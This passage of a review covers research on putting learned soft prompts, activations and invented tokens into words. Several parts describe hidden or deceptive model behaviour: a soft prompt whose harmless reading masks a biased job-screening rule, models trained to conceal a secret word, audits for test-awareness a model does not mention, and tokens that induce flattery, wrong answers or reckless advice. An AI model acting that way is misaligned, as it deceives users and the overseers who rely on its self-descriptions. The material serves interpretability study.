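| SST-5: film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews: topic of a news story | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj: subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC: type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

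The overlap score combines how many of the target's words appear in the reading with how many of the reading's words belong to the target. A score of 94% usually means one wrong word. On four tasks, the readings almost exactly matched the target, and the prompts lost at most 2% of their accuracy. On TREC, the overlap was lower and the loss of accuracy was larger, perhaps because it is hard to learn any effective prompt for that task.

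With one prompt, the model graded film reviews on the five-point scale, but the prompt's nearest words formed a line of computer code for keeping a number within a range. Its accuracy was 50.5%, about average for the task. The nearest words of another prompt for the same task formed a sentence about people who are not necessarily "passive sheep".

Where the overlap was imperfect, the wrong words were often the informative ones. "Terrible", one of the five grades, replaced "passive" in one version of the sheep sentence and also appeared in the line of code. In a prompt for sorting news stories by topic, the stray words included "Category" and "Messi", a footballer's name.

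The kind of target text also made some difference. Averaged over the five tasks, prompts that read as instructions for another task lost 2.2% of their accuracy, while those that read as random sentences lost 0.6%. The frozen model may still have responded slightly to the wrong instructions. But on four tasks the instruction prompts also ended up closer to their targets, which alone could have lowered their accuracy.

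Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five true descriptions of each task and pushed prompts towards those. Accuracy fell by 1.6% on average, about the same as for irrelevant text, which they took as further evidence that a prompt's nearest words have nothing to do with the task. The comparison is rough, and true descriptions reduced accuracy less on three tasks and more on two when compared with the irrelevant instructions alone.

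### Why one reading fits many behaviours

Nearest-word reading replaces a vector with the closest item in the model's vocabulary. In GPT-2 Large, this reduces an embedding of 1,280 numbers to one of about 50,000 items, so infinitely many vectors give the same word.

In the earlier two-number example, where a stands for brevity and b for bluntness, suppose the vocabulary has the word "brief" at (1, 0) and the word "blunt" at (0, 1). Any token with a + b = 2 fits the training examples perfectly. The nearest word to a token at (1.01, 0.99) is "brief", and the nearest word to one at (0.99, 1.01) is "blunt", although the model treats the two tokens almost identically. Its response to a brief, polite answer is 1.01 with the first and 0.99 with the second. A token for pure brevity, at (2, 0), also has "brief" as its nearest word, but the model's response to the same answer is then 2.

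Vectors that share a reading may still have different effects, because a soft prompt enters before the first layer of a deep network and every later layer can amplify small differences between vectors. Khashabi and colleagues explain waywardness this way, and their results for different model sizes fit the explanation. On the two-grade film reviews, the relative loss was 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% with the largest.

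Very short prompts are less flexible. With four vectors, the overlap stayed below 60%, but with 14 or more it was close to perfect, with little loss of accuracy.

All these prompts came from a search for misleading readings. The search started from the chosen text, and the penalty pulled every vector towards it. The experiments therefore show that such prompts exist and are easy to make, but not that ordinary training produces them. Ordinary prompts more often read as a jumble, which doesn't mislead anyone.

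The result matters most when a prompt's nearest words read well, because a fluent reading is very easy to fake. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The prompt discriminates against a minority group, but its nearest words give a harmless description of the task. Customers who try it on a few applications may not notice, especially if none come from that group.

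### Real words that explain nothing

One response is to make the prompt readable during training. Patel and colleagues require a reading to be faithful, meaning it captures what the soft prompt does, and scrutable, meaning people can understand it. Allowing only the embeddings of real words guarantees faithfulness, because the model then receives exactly the words that people see.

For scrutability, Patel and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

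perplexity = exp(−(1/k) · Σ log p(w_i | the words before w_i)).

One study used reinforcement learning to search for prompts made of real words that made DistilGPT2, a small language model, classify film reviews as positive or negative. The search rewarded accuracy and, in some runs, low perplexity. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and high for word salad.

With accuracy as the only goal, the five-word prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" reached 81% accuracy. Adding a small weight on perplexity produced "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which reached 71%. With perplexity as the only goal, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and the prompt was still not a sentence. Longer prompts had lower perplexity partly because they repeated words, as in a run of "Site" followed by a run of "Manager".

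Patel and colleagues conclude that readability and performance trade off, and that perplexity may be a poor measure of readability. Their models were small, so the trade-off could be weaker in models that follow written instructions well.

The 81% prompt also shows that a prompt can be faithful in this sense and still be hard to understand. Its five words are all the model receives, yet a reader could not guess from them that the task involves film reviews, or why these words help.

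### Having the model describe its own prompt

Nearest-word reading treats each vector separately and ignores what the model does with it. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, instead read the prompt after the model had begun to process it. Their method, InSPEcT, runs the same model twice:

1. In the first pass, the model processes the soft prompt, and the researchers save its internal vectors at one layer, one for each position in the prompt.
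2. In the second pass, the model receives several sample task descriptions, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", followed by a row of placeholder x's. The researchers overwrite the placeholders' internal vectors with the saved ones and let the model continue writing.

If the saved vectors act on the model like a task description, it should continue with a description of the task in the same format. (A simpler option is self-verbalization, in which people put the learned token into an ordinary question and let the model answer.)

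Ramati and colleagues tried this on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the same tasks as Khashabi and colleagues. They left out TREC, where both the prompts and the descriptions were poor. Many descriptions for the other tasks were accurate. One prompt for sorting news produced "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", which names all four classes. The descriptions generally improved as the prompts became more accurate and longer.

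A description can still leave out something the prompt does. For the five-grade film reviews, many descriptions mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that these prompts had not captured the full scale, and the model did often confuse neighbouring grades. But it labelled 43% of the "terrible" reviews correctly, so the prompt had captured that grade at least partly.

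Their most relevant experiment concerned shortcuts. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Some words appear disproportionately often with one answer, as "outside" does with implication. A model can raise its score by relying on them instead of comparing the two sentences.

Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts of 14 vectors each on SNLI and saved them at intervals over eight rounds of training. For each saved prompt, they had the model write down which features it used for each answer. They then counted three groups of words in the output: the five shortcut words that earlier research had tied most strongly to each answer, the ten most common words, and ten random words. The shortcut words became more frequent than in the output for untrained prompts from early in training, while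 the other two groups became slightly rarer.

They also measured whether the model's predictions relied on the shortcuts. If 65% of the pairs containing "outside" are true cases of implication and the model predicts implication for 70% of them, the bias for that word is 5 percentage points. Bias was generally positive when the output contained shortcut words and centred on zero when it did not. A sign test, which compares how often the bias is positive in the two groups, gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

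That p-value probably overstates the evidence. Ten prompts, eight saved versions and fifteen words give about 1,200 combinations, but they come from only ten training runs on one dataset, so they are far from independent.

The result is also only a correlation. Shortcut words in the descriptions and bias in the predictions could both increase during training without the same part of the prompt causing both. As a causal test, Ramati and colleagues suggest that future work edit a description, turn it back into a soft prompt, and see whether performance changes accordingly. Another test would be to retrain the prompts on a version of SNLI in which "outside" no longer predicts the answer. If the word then disappeared from the descriptions along with the bias, that would be much stronger evidence that the descriptions reveal the shortcut.

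Although the finding is a correlation, it still provides more information about a soft prompt than nearest words have. Waywardness shows that nearest words can be unrelated to a prompt's behaviour. InSPEcT's descriptions contained particular words that researchers could check against the model's errors, and on average the model made the errors those words suggested.

### Training a translator

InSPEcT needs no training, but it works only with certain pairs of layers. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that most of the 1,024 possible pairs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave nonsense. They instead trained a second copy of the model to take a soft prompt as input and describe the prompt's task.

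Training a translator requires many soft prompts whose tasks are known. For classification, Kongsomjit and colleagues generated 5,500 small datasets, each with five related labels such as "star", "comet", "galaxy", "planet" and "nebula", and fitted a soft prompt of 20 vectors to each. For a second translator, they fitted prompts to a more varied set of 539 language tasks, and the translator learned to reproduce each task's written instructions.

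On classification prompts it had not seen, the first translator recovered 80% of the labels on average, where InSPEcT recovered none. To test the second translator, Kongsomjit and colleagues replaced each soft prompt with its translation and measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones. The soft prompts scored about 0.70. The translations scored 0.22, or 32% as much, and InSPEcT's descriptions scored 13% as much. The researchers sampled ten translations for each prompt and kept the one that did best on the training examples, which favored the translations.

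The original human-written instructions did only slightly better than the translations, so most of the soft prompt's advantage comes from something that even a correct description of the task leaves out. This could be the exact format of the answers, finer distinctions between them, or shortcuts in the data.

The translator is unlikely to reveal which, because every soft prompt in its training set was paired with the official description of the task, whatever the prompt had learned. If a prompt for judging film reviews had learned to count exclamation marks, the correct translation would still have been "classify the sentiment". The training therefore rewards naming the intended concept even when the vectors encode a shortcut. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator can describe the task but not how the prompt solves it, and they propose training future translators on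 tasks built from known smaller steps.

One of their prompts, which had to sort sentences into "pity", "empathy", "compassion", "mercy" and "sorrow", shows this gap clearly. The translation listed all five labels correctly, but the prompt's accuracy was only 41%. Kongsomjit and colleagues use such cases to dispute the link that Ramati and colleagues found between accuracy and readable descriptions. They suggest that the prompt may encode the right instructions but the model may fail to carry them out. Another explanation is that the prompt stores the possible answers, as Lester and colleagues' nearest words suggested, but little about how to choose between them.

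Translations can also be fluent but wrong. For the five-grade film reviews, the second translator produced instructions for sorting messages into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". Someone without the training data could not tell from the text that this was an error.

A description produced with a soft prompt may also be useful for reasons other than the learned vectors. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) fitted soft prompts to a vision-language model for object detection. With a soft prompt in place, the model described the objects, and a summary of those descriptions became a written prompt. The written prompt scored 12.5 on a standard measure of detection. The same steps without the soft prompt gave 12.2, so the learned vectors added only 0.3 points overall, though they added 4.1 on aerial pictures, where the model was weak. Without that comparison, the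 whole score might have been attributed to information from the soft prompt.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Besides soft prompts, researchers try to put other kinds of vector into words, including activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer while it processes one token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that learns without correct descriptions, so it doesn't depend on official ones as the translator does.

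A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error,

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached a point where the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation between activations. They used the method in safety audits of Anthropic's models, for example to look for signs that a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

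The researchers point out that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. The text stays readable because the verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and a penalty then keeps its output close to that style. The text also contains false details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and confirm their findings by other methods.

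*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that there is a more basic problem than false details. Successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that the text is right about what the activation does.

In one example, a description lists words that accompany the state, such as "unfortunately" and "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the vector. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new wording shifted the reconstructed vector.

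The same could happen with a token fitted to answers that are all brief and blunt. A text about "brief, blunt answers" might identify the token's vector very well without showing which of the two features the model responds to.

Šekrst and Geld contrast reconstruction with intervention. In an earlier study at Anthropic, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have refuted the explanation, because the answer should not have changed in this way if the feature had not represented the state.

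Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. When they deleted single claims from the descriptions, the reconstruction error rose more for true claims than for false ones. But it also rose more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that a claim helps reconstruction by being close to the right topic, and that true claims help more because they are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the text the model was reading, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

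*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), by researchers in the MATS training programme, tests the argument more directly. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one that began by imitating deliberately false descriptions. The first accounted for 70% of the variation and the second for 68%. But only 0.7% of the second autoencoder's claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% of the first's. The first autoencoder's share had also fallen during training, from 21%.

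The false descriptions almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each normal description, which covers that last word, still accounted for 67% of the variation. So a description may identify its target mostly through a small true part, even when the rest is wrong, as Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts. The experiment used one small model. Anthropic's autoencoder for a much larger model makes plausible claims about the general theme 64% of the time, and about details 24% of the time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also reports cases in which reconstruction depends on a claim's wording even though the claim is false.

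The method can work well for finding hidden content. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that others had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and put the difference into words, which recovered the secret for most of the models. This task only required identifying the hidden word.

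Whether a model relies on a shortcut is harder to determine, because it depends on what the model would have done without it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built a test for this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They showed a model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. Another language model then had to judge from the autoencoder's description alone whether the mark had influenced the answer.

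Scores on this test improved only during the first 100 steps of training, although reconstruction kept improving up to step 500. Giving the autoencoder information from more layers and from earlier positions improved most of the other scores but not this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite earlier work in which several such methods, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

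Šekrst and Geld propose checking a claim in a description by editing it and passing both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the reconstructed vector stays the same, the reconstruction score never supported that claim. If the vector changes, one can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the behaviour changes as the claim implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already done this with a model that was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones and added the difference to the activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, sometimes with odd endings such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

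## Invented words that steer a language model

A soft prompt comes before every input, so it never has to work as part of a sentence. In neologism learning, however, users write the learned token into ordinary requests, beside words such as "not" and "and", and expect the model to treat it as a word. If the model does so even in requests unlike those used in training, that is evidence about what the token means.

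### The case for new words

In a February 2025 position paper, Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the gap between human and machine concepts with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Other researchers had extracted some of AlphaZero's concepts and taught them to four grandmasters. A word for such a concept is easier to use, and to combine with other words, than a paragraph describing it each time.

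A new word also brings fewer assumptions. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give such a concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment. However, their later tokens have labels such as "~flattery" and "~wrong", which again invite readers to assume that the model's concepts match human ones.

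The paper's first experiment replaced the word "ensure" with a learned token in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. The model, an early version of Gemma, never met these limits with the ordinary word but often did with the token. Both ranges were longer than the model's usual answers, so a token that meant only "write more" could account for much of the improvement. A request for 50 words would help test this explanation.

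Another token, meant to make answers more varied, worked on a task very unlike its training examples. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on general questions, each paired with an answer that differed from earlier ones. They then had the model repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the token, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number picked at random. With the token, the guesses were much more varied.

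### Learning from pairs of answers

In the larger study of October 2025, each request for "a ⟨new token⟩ answer" comes with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected one that represents the model's default behaviour. The loss compares the two:

L(e) = −log σ(β · [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]) − log σ(β · r(chosen)),

where r(y) = log p(y | x, e) − log p₀(y | x).

Here p₀ is the model before fitting, so r(y) is the amount by which fitting has raised the log-probability of answer y. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. (Park and colleagues print the first term this way. The October paper has a plus sign where the correction for p₀ should be subtracted, which looks like a misprint.)

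With β = 0.2, the value Park and colleagues used, the loss starts at 1.39. If fitting raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 and lowers the rejected one's by 5, the gap between them grows by 15 and the loss falls to 0.18. If fitting instead lowers the chosen answer's by 5 and the rejected one's by 20, the gap still grows by 15, but the loss only falls to 1.36. The second term therefore penalizes a token that only steers the model away from its usual answers.

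Hewitt and colleagues also tried the simpler loss, which uses only the chosen answers. Tokens trained with it closed 70% of the gap between the model's default behaviour and the training answers, averaged over seven concepts, compared with 92% for tokens trained with the preference loss. The difference was largest for a token meant to fill answers with the word "like" (30% against 103%).

The preference loss rewards anything that distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones. For the seven concepts, a stronger model wrote the chosen answers, while the rejected ones reflected Gemma's defaults. A token could therefore learn the stronger model's style instead of, or along with, its concept. Training a control token with the stronger model's ordinary answers as the chosen ones could test this.

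### How far the tokens move the answers

Hewitt and colleagues tested the seven tokens on 100 new questions from the same collection as the 700 training questions. Programs counted the words and sentences in the answers, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10 for flattery, refusal and wrongness.

| Intended concept | Gemma's default | Training answers | Gap closed by the token |
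|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% |
| Short answer | 787 words | 90 words | 105% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% |
| Flattery | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% |
| Refusal | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% |
| Wrong answer | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% |

The exception is the token for long answers, which produced about 1,040 words on average. A detailed written instruction to be exhaustive closed only 39% of the same gap, so the limit may come from the frozen model rather than the token.

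These scores measure only the concept. A low word count, for example, could mean that an answer is concise or that it is useless. To check answer quality with their own two tokens, "~short" and "~kidmode", Park and colleagues had a language model grade the answers for accuracy and relevance. The median grade was 9 out of 10 with either token, the same as for the unmodified model.

Hewitt and colleagues also picked five more complex concepts at random from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. One was "references to islands and geographical locations". With the token for that concept, an answer about getting promoted compared the reader to someone surrounded by water who cannot reach the mainland. This time Gemma wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers, so the other model's style could not serve as a shortcut in training.

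AxBench gives 0 to 2 points each for showing the concept, for fluency and for following the question, and combines them so that the total is 0 if any of the three is 0. The tokens averaged between 1.54 and 1.91, while the training answers averaged between 1.72 and 1.92. Answers without the concept scored at most 0.4. The lowest token score was for references to payments, where the answers always showed the concept but followed the question less well. A high concept score still leaves some ambiguity about what a token means. An answer that mentions islands and no other places would probably satisfy the grader, so the islands token could score well without covering "geographical locations" at all.

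### A word or a switch

To make the tokens less dependent on a single sentence, Hewitt and colleagues trained new tokens for five of the concepts. They used ten wordings of the request and six negated versions, such as "Give me an answer which is not ⟨new token⟩", for which they swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They also trained a version with a penalty on the length (norm) of the embedding.

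| Test request | Trained on one wording | Trained on many | Many, with norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| One token, various wordings | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| One token, negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two tokens | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two tokens, at least one negated | 80% | 76% | 89% |

Tokens trained on many wordings depended much less on the original one. They also had about ten times as many training steps, however, so variety may not be the only cause. The test was also only partly new to them, because two of the four wordings in the second row and both of the negated ones in the third had appeared in their training.

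The scores for negation can be misleading because they are 100% minus the share of the gap closed. A token that stopped working whenever its sentence changed would get a perfect score. The tokens trained on one wording had never occurred with "not", and they scored 76%, so the negated requests still closed 24% of the gap. Similar requests without "not" closed 75%. This difference is good evidence that the model applied "not" to the tokens much as it would to a word.

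The norm penalty added 0.1 · max(‖e‖ − 1, 0) to the loss, so it penalized only embeddings longer than 1. It helped in every row except requests for two concepts, where the score fell from 76% to 54%. This drop is surprising because in image generators, overly long vectors drown out the rest of the sentence.

With the penalty, the tokens apparently still worked in pairs when a request was for one concept without the other, but interfered with each other when it was for both. If the penalty had simply weakened the tokens in pairs, the wanted concept would have scored 54% in either case. Assuming a request's score is the average for the two concepts, a request for only one would then have scored 77% even with no trace of the unwanted one, but the tokens reached 89%.

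Africa and Holmes compared their tokens for reckless advice with ordinary words, using each as the model's only standing instruction. A written instruction to give dangerous advice multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by a factor of about 50 to one million. The token multiplied those odds by two to five on the Qwen model and had no effect on Gemma. In training, the token had always been part of a longer request or question, so appearing alone was a new context for it.

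### Two learned tokens in one request

Park and colleagues also combined their tokens. Alone, "~short" closed 95.5% of its gap and "~kidmode" closed 69.2%. Together, they closed 84.5% and 23.4%, respectively. Short answers and answers for children should be easy to combine, so the intended concepts don't explain the drop. The training answers for "~short" may explain it. One of them is brief but mentions neural stem cells and glial cells, so the token could have come to mean adult, technical prose as well as brevity. Training "~short" on brief answers written for readers of all ages would test that.

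A score for two tokens together is hard to judge without knowing how the model handles the same combination in plain English. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, made this comparison for 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in French, in capitals or in 10 to 50 words. They fitted each token so that the frozen model would give nearly the same probabilities for each next word with the token in its input as with a written instruction. The token therefore copies what the instruction means to the model, which avoids much of the ambiguity of examples, but the method works only for concepts that people can already put into words.

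Radevski and colleagues also trained a linking token, a learned "and", on pairs of behaviours. They tested it on new combinations with Qwen3-8B and counted an answer as correct only if it met every demand. With the tokens placed side by side, 62% of answers were correct for two behaviours and 33% for three. The ordinary word "and" raised these figures to 66% and 47%, while the learned "and" raised them to 77% and 60%. Written instructions reached 72% and 54%.

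Order mattered much more for the tokens than for the written instructions. With three tokens side by side, accuracy differed by an average of 56 percentage points between the best and worst order. The difference was 18 points for written instructions and 26 for the learned "and".

On a Gemma 3 model of the size that Hewitt and colleagues used, plain instructions succeeded for only 40% of new pairs, about the same as tokens with the learned "and" (37%). The two studies used different behaviours, but part of the loss in two-token requests may occur because a small model has difficulty with any double request.

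Accuracy on training pairs can also be a poor guide to how well the learned "and" works on new pairs. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, Radevski and colleagues started the token from the embedding of the ordinary word "and" and trained it with and without a penalty that kept its direction away from those of the behaviour tokens. Both versions scored 94.2% on pairs from training, but on new pairs the version with the penalty scored 70.8% and the other 55.2%.

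### Does "likely" mean more than "short"?

In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained three tokens together. "Short" stood for brief answers, "numerical" for answers with more numbers, and "likely" for answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. An answer counted as likely if its average log-probability per byte was at least 0.03 higher than the reference answer's, which makes each byte about 3% more probable. People can't judge this by reading, so "likely" resembles the machine concepts that motivated the method.

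They checked each training answer for all three properties and wrote requests for every combination of properties the answer had. "Likely" was hard to learn. When they trained it alone, the loss fell at most a tenth as much as for an easier concept, so in joint training they gave the examples that asked only for "likely" ten times the weight.

Brevity was an obvious shortcut because the training data had 289 examples labelled both short and likely, compared with 78 labelled both numerical and likely. The published counts don't fit their caption, which says the 176 examples labelled "likely" include those with additional labels. If each count instead covers only examples with exactly those labels, 58% of the likely answers were also short.

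The results on new questions were as follows:

| Request | Answers that were short | Numerical | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 33% | 72% |
| Numerical | 5% | 97% | 10% |
| Likely | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| Short, numerical | 40% | 89% | 55% |
| Short, likely | 66% | 15% | 74% |
| Numerical, likely | 4% | 77% | 24% |
| All three | 39% | 47% | 67% |

The token did far better than putting five examples in the prompt, which gave likely answers only 28% of the time. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that part of the token's meaning came from the answers that were both short and likely. They argue that the token doesn't simply shorten answers, because requests for a numerical, likely answer produced a short one only 4% of the time.

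That rules out the simplest version of the shortcut, in which "likely" is a copy of "short". If it were, asking for a numerical, likely answer would have produced a short one about as often as asking for a short, numerical answer did, which was 40% of the time. Adding "likely" to "numerical" also raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24%, with no increase in short ones.

A mixture of the two meanings remains quite plausible. When the answers were no longer short, the token's success rate fell from 67% to 24%. Asking for a short answer also produced a likely one slightly more often (72%) than asking for a likely answer did (67%), so the "likely" token on its own had no advantage over "short".

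Even the rise from 10% to 24% may have a simpler cause. An answer counts as short only below a fixed length, so the token could have shortened long answers without bringing them under that limit. The answers also became less numerical, and that change alone could have made them more probable.

A fairer test would compare answers of equal length, but the table doesn't have enough detail for that, because anywhere from a tenth to all of the answers to the "likely" request that weren't short could have been likely. One could also retrain the token on pairs whose chosen and rejected answers are equally long, so that brevity no longer reduces the loss.

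### Tokens for procedures

Combinations are easier to judge when every answer is right or wrong, as with the digit operations that Berthon and colleagues taught through learned tokens. One token, trained only to turn odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1, had an average success rate of 36% in new combinations, but the rate depended heavily on the other operation. It was 99% when the other operation left the digits unchanged, 95% when it turned odd digits into 1 and even digits into 0, and 0% when it added or subtracted one.

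This is what would happen if the token made the model ignore the other operation. Ignoring an operation that changes nothing is harmless. So is ignoring the one that turns odd digits into 1 and even digits into 0, because it doesn't affect the final result whether it comes first or second. But adding one makes every odd digit even and every even digit odd, so a model that ignores it gets every digit wrong. The token had apparently come to mean "do only this", which can't be distinguished from the intended meaning on single operations.

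Training on combinations of up to three operations largely removed the problem, and every held-out operation then succeeded between 73% and 91% of the time. Some of the problem remained in longer chains. Three-operation chains that included adding one succeeded only 21% of the time, compared with 83% for those that included sorting in ascending order.

The token's place in the input also mattered. Berthon and colleagues fitted a soft prompt with the same number of vectors, 20, but put it before the whole input instead of where the operation's name would go. The token and the soft prompt were both almost perfect with familiar operations, but the soft prompt did worse with held-out ones. In a test with one held-out operation, five vectors were enough for familiar combinations, while accuracy on new ones declined once there were more than 20 vectors. Berthon and colleagues suggest that a token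 with fewer vectors has less room to memorise particular combinations.

Two tokens that were trained separately, the odd-and-even one and one that shifts digits to the right, also worked when joined, without further training. The model did better with the pair than with up to 100 examples of each operation in its prompt, at every length of digit string.

The same approach worked in ordinary language. Berthon and colleagues fitted one token for modus ponens (if A then B; A; therefore B) and another for the statistical syllogism (most As are B; this is an A; so it is probably B). A small Llama model that had rarely managed either form then wrote short texts that often contained both, although no training example had combined them. The prompts also defined each form and gave an example, with its token in place of its name, so they supplied part of the information the model needed. Removing the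 definitions would show how much the tokens contribute by themselves.

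## Asking a model what its new word means

Once a language model has a learned token, people can ask it what the token means. Hewitt and colleagues call the answer a self-verbalization. Asking takes much less work than testing the token in hundreds of requests, and the answer might include features that nobody thought to test for. But a language model will produce a fluent definition for almost any word, including one it has no information about, so someone has to check the answer against what the token does.

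### "Lack" as a word for a short answer

In an early, informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues took a token that started from a word with little meaning of its own and trained it on one-sentence answers. They named it "~singlesentence", but the model receives only the embedding, so the name should not have revealed what the token meant. They then asked Gemma to list ten synonyms for it.

Gemma's response defined the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and gave its pronunciation as "ti-ak-o-i". The synonyms were "no", "lack", "absence", "negation", "denial", "un-", "without", "not", "zero" and "void". In his blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt recalls that the team had hoped for something like "short" or "concise" and considered the list a negative result.

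They tried "lack" anyway, ending each question with "Give me a lack answer" where the token would have gone. Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2, so this one word closed

(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 65%

of the gap between Gemma's default and the training answers. When the question was how to make tiramisu, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and ended with "Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

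Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. To a person, they look unrelated to the token's meaning, but they make a model behave much as the token does. Hewitt adds that "lack" captured something the plain English request missed. Gemma writes less tersely when people ask for a single-sentence answer than when they use "lack" or the token itself.

Gemma invented the explanation, including the false Greek etymology, but at least one of the words that came with it had a real effect. Perhaps the vector made words for absence more probable, since a one-sentence answer leaves out most of what Gemma would normally include. Gemma may then have made up a dictionary entry to fit those words, as it might for any unfamiliar term. The test of "lack" gives some support to the idea that the vector favors words for absence.

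It is hard to say how surprising the effect of "lack" is, because Hewitt and colleagues don't report results for the other nine words or for words picked at random. In their later tests, asking for a "record" answer left Gemma's average at 42.8 sentences, so not every odd noun shortens the answers. But asking for a "text" answer cut the average to 17.7, almost as much as "lack" did, and "text" has no obvious connection with brevity either. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so the shared effect may reflect similar training. Testing "lack" on another developer's model would help settle this.

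The team later trained a second token on single-sentence answers. This time Gemma's synonyms included "statement", "declaration" and "citation", with no words for absence. The second token started from a different word, and the question about it was worded differently. Either difference could explain the change, but a model's account of a token clearly depends on more than the concept in the training examples.

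### Synonyms, questionnaires and plug-in evaluation

To make the method more systematic, Hewitt and colleagues asked for five synonyms and ended the prompt with the sentence that the token had appeared in during training, "Give me a ⟨new token⟩ answer", so that the token would have the same effect as it had then. They also wrote the start of Gemma's reply ("Ok, here's a list of 5 synonyms"), which made Gemma list synonyms without suggesting any particular one.

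A single word can't describe much, so Gemma also answered a questionnaire about the token. Gemma had to give synonyms, describe the answers the token produces, name the sentiment it would respond with, and write an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. Each question came in three versions, two of which gave a reason for asking, such as "I am trying to understand your behavior." Gemma also answered a nearly identical questionnaire without the token. Gemini-2.5-Flash then condensed both sets of answers into one instruction.

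Plug-in evaluation checks the results by replacing the token in a request with the synonym or the written instruction and measuring how much of the gap the replacement closes, as in the calculation for "lack". Hewitt and colleagues used the same seven concepts to test how well tokens steer answers.

| Intended concept | Starting word | Some of Gemma's synonyms | Most common synonym | Best synonym | Long description |
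|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific | −1% | 24% | 39% |
| Short answer | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 36% | 58% | 110% |
| Single sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record, text | 86% | 86% | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 2% | 5% | 32% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 17% | 33% | 100% |
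| Refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient, nonfunctional | 23% | 44% | 76% |
| Wrong answer | single | small, tiny, little, mini | 13% | 24% | 127% |

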